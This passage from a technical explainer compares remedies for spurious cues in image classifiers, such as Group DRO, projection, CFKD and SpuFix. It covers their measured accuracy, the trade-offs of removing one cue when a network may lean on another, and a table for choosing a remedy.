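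Averaged over the nine versions, their results were as follows. Average group accuracy counts every group equally, whatever its size.

| Remedy | Average group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalty on a direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

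CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. However, on one version of the tissue samples, it left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

The comparison favours CFKD partly because its "expert" was a network trained on a balanced version of the same data, which gave CFKD knowledge that the other remedies lacked. A person could replace this network, but with four altered images for each original, a set of 1,000 images would require about 4,000 judgements. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers. Deep feature reweighting had only 32 images to work with on most datasets, and the network had already seen all of them in training. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably weakened the method.

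All the remedies except CFKD require labels marking which images contain the cue. For the results above, the researchers used the true labels. They then tried to obtain labels with spectral relevance analysis, which groups attribution maps. On four of the nine versions, they could not get usable labels. On the other five, the remedies generally did worse than with the true labels. Getting usable groups sometimes took extensive adjustment, and the researchers doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have obtained the same groups.

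Small groups also make it hard to choose a remedy's settings. With only two validation images in a group, one changed prediction moves that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. An engineer can easily pick a poor setting, or conclude that a remedy has worked when it hasn't.

### What a correction can cost

Removing one cue can make a network rely more on another. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using the UrbanCars dataset, described earlier, and ImageNet-W, a dataset that adds a watermark to ImageNet's test images.

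As an invented example, suppose the scene and the second object in UrbanCars each add 3 to the logit of "urban car" and the car's body adds 2. If engineers shuffle the scenes during training, the scene no longer helps predict the label, so its contribution falls. The network can compensate by relying more on the second object, which still matches most of the labels. The second object might then add 5 while the body still adds 2. In a test that changed only the scene, the fix would appear completely successful even though the network now relies more on the second object.

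Correcting one class can also make the model worse at recognising others. Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious features in their study were core features for another class. For example, projecting the flower feature out of the whole network to correct "monarch butterfly" would make daisies harder to recognise. SpuFix avoids this by changing only the logit of the affected class.

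Sometimes a spurious feature lowers accuracy on its own class. Models are more likely to classify an image labelled "car wheel" as a type of car when it shows most of the car. Accuracy on the highest-ranked images of this class was 54.2 points lower than on the lowest-ranked ones. Such gaps appeared in 15.7% of the classes studied. In the five classes with the strongest effect, 80% of the high-ranked test images contained objects from several ImageNet classes, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones. In these cases, it makes more sense to correct the labels or crop the images than to make the network ignore cars.

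Correcting for a spurious feature can lower accuracy. Khani and Liang proved that removing spurious information can have this effect even in a simple linear model with noiseless data. An image classifier may also depend on the spurious cue as context. For example, removing every spurious feature for "seat belt" would take away all five of the network's most important features for that class. Before removing a cue, engineers therefore need to decide whether it will still appear with the object where they plan to use the network.

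### Choosing a remedy

The choice depends mainly on what engineers know about the cue and which images they have:

| What is known or available | Suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A component that responds to the cue and the class it affects | SpuFix | Leaves the cue's average contribution |
| Images of one class with and without the cue | Projection or a penalty on the direction | Can remove anything that always accompanies the cue |
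| Labelled images of every combination of class and cue | Deep feature reweighting or Group DRO | Does badly if a combination is missing or very rare |
| A feature that measures the strength of the cue | Retraining on low-spuriosity images | May not stop the cue alone from triggering the class |
| The cue is somewhere in the background | Background swapping | Also removes useful context |
| The cue is unknown, but an expert can judge altered images | CFKD | Requires an image generator and many judgements |

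A watermark is well suited to pasting onto images of every class because it is easy to copy and carries no useful information about the object. Texture and skin colour are harder to correct because they are part of the object, so swapping the background does not remove them. Penalizing a direction can make a network less sensitive to them, provided the direction does not also represent something the task requires.

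After applying any remedy, engineers should test the network on photographs of the object without the cue and of the cue without the object. They should also repeat any earlier tests for other cues, in case the network has started to rely on one of those instead.
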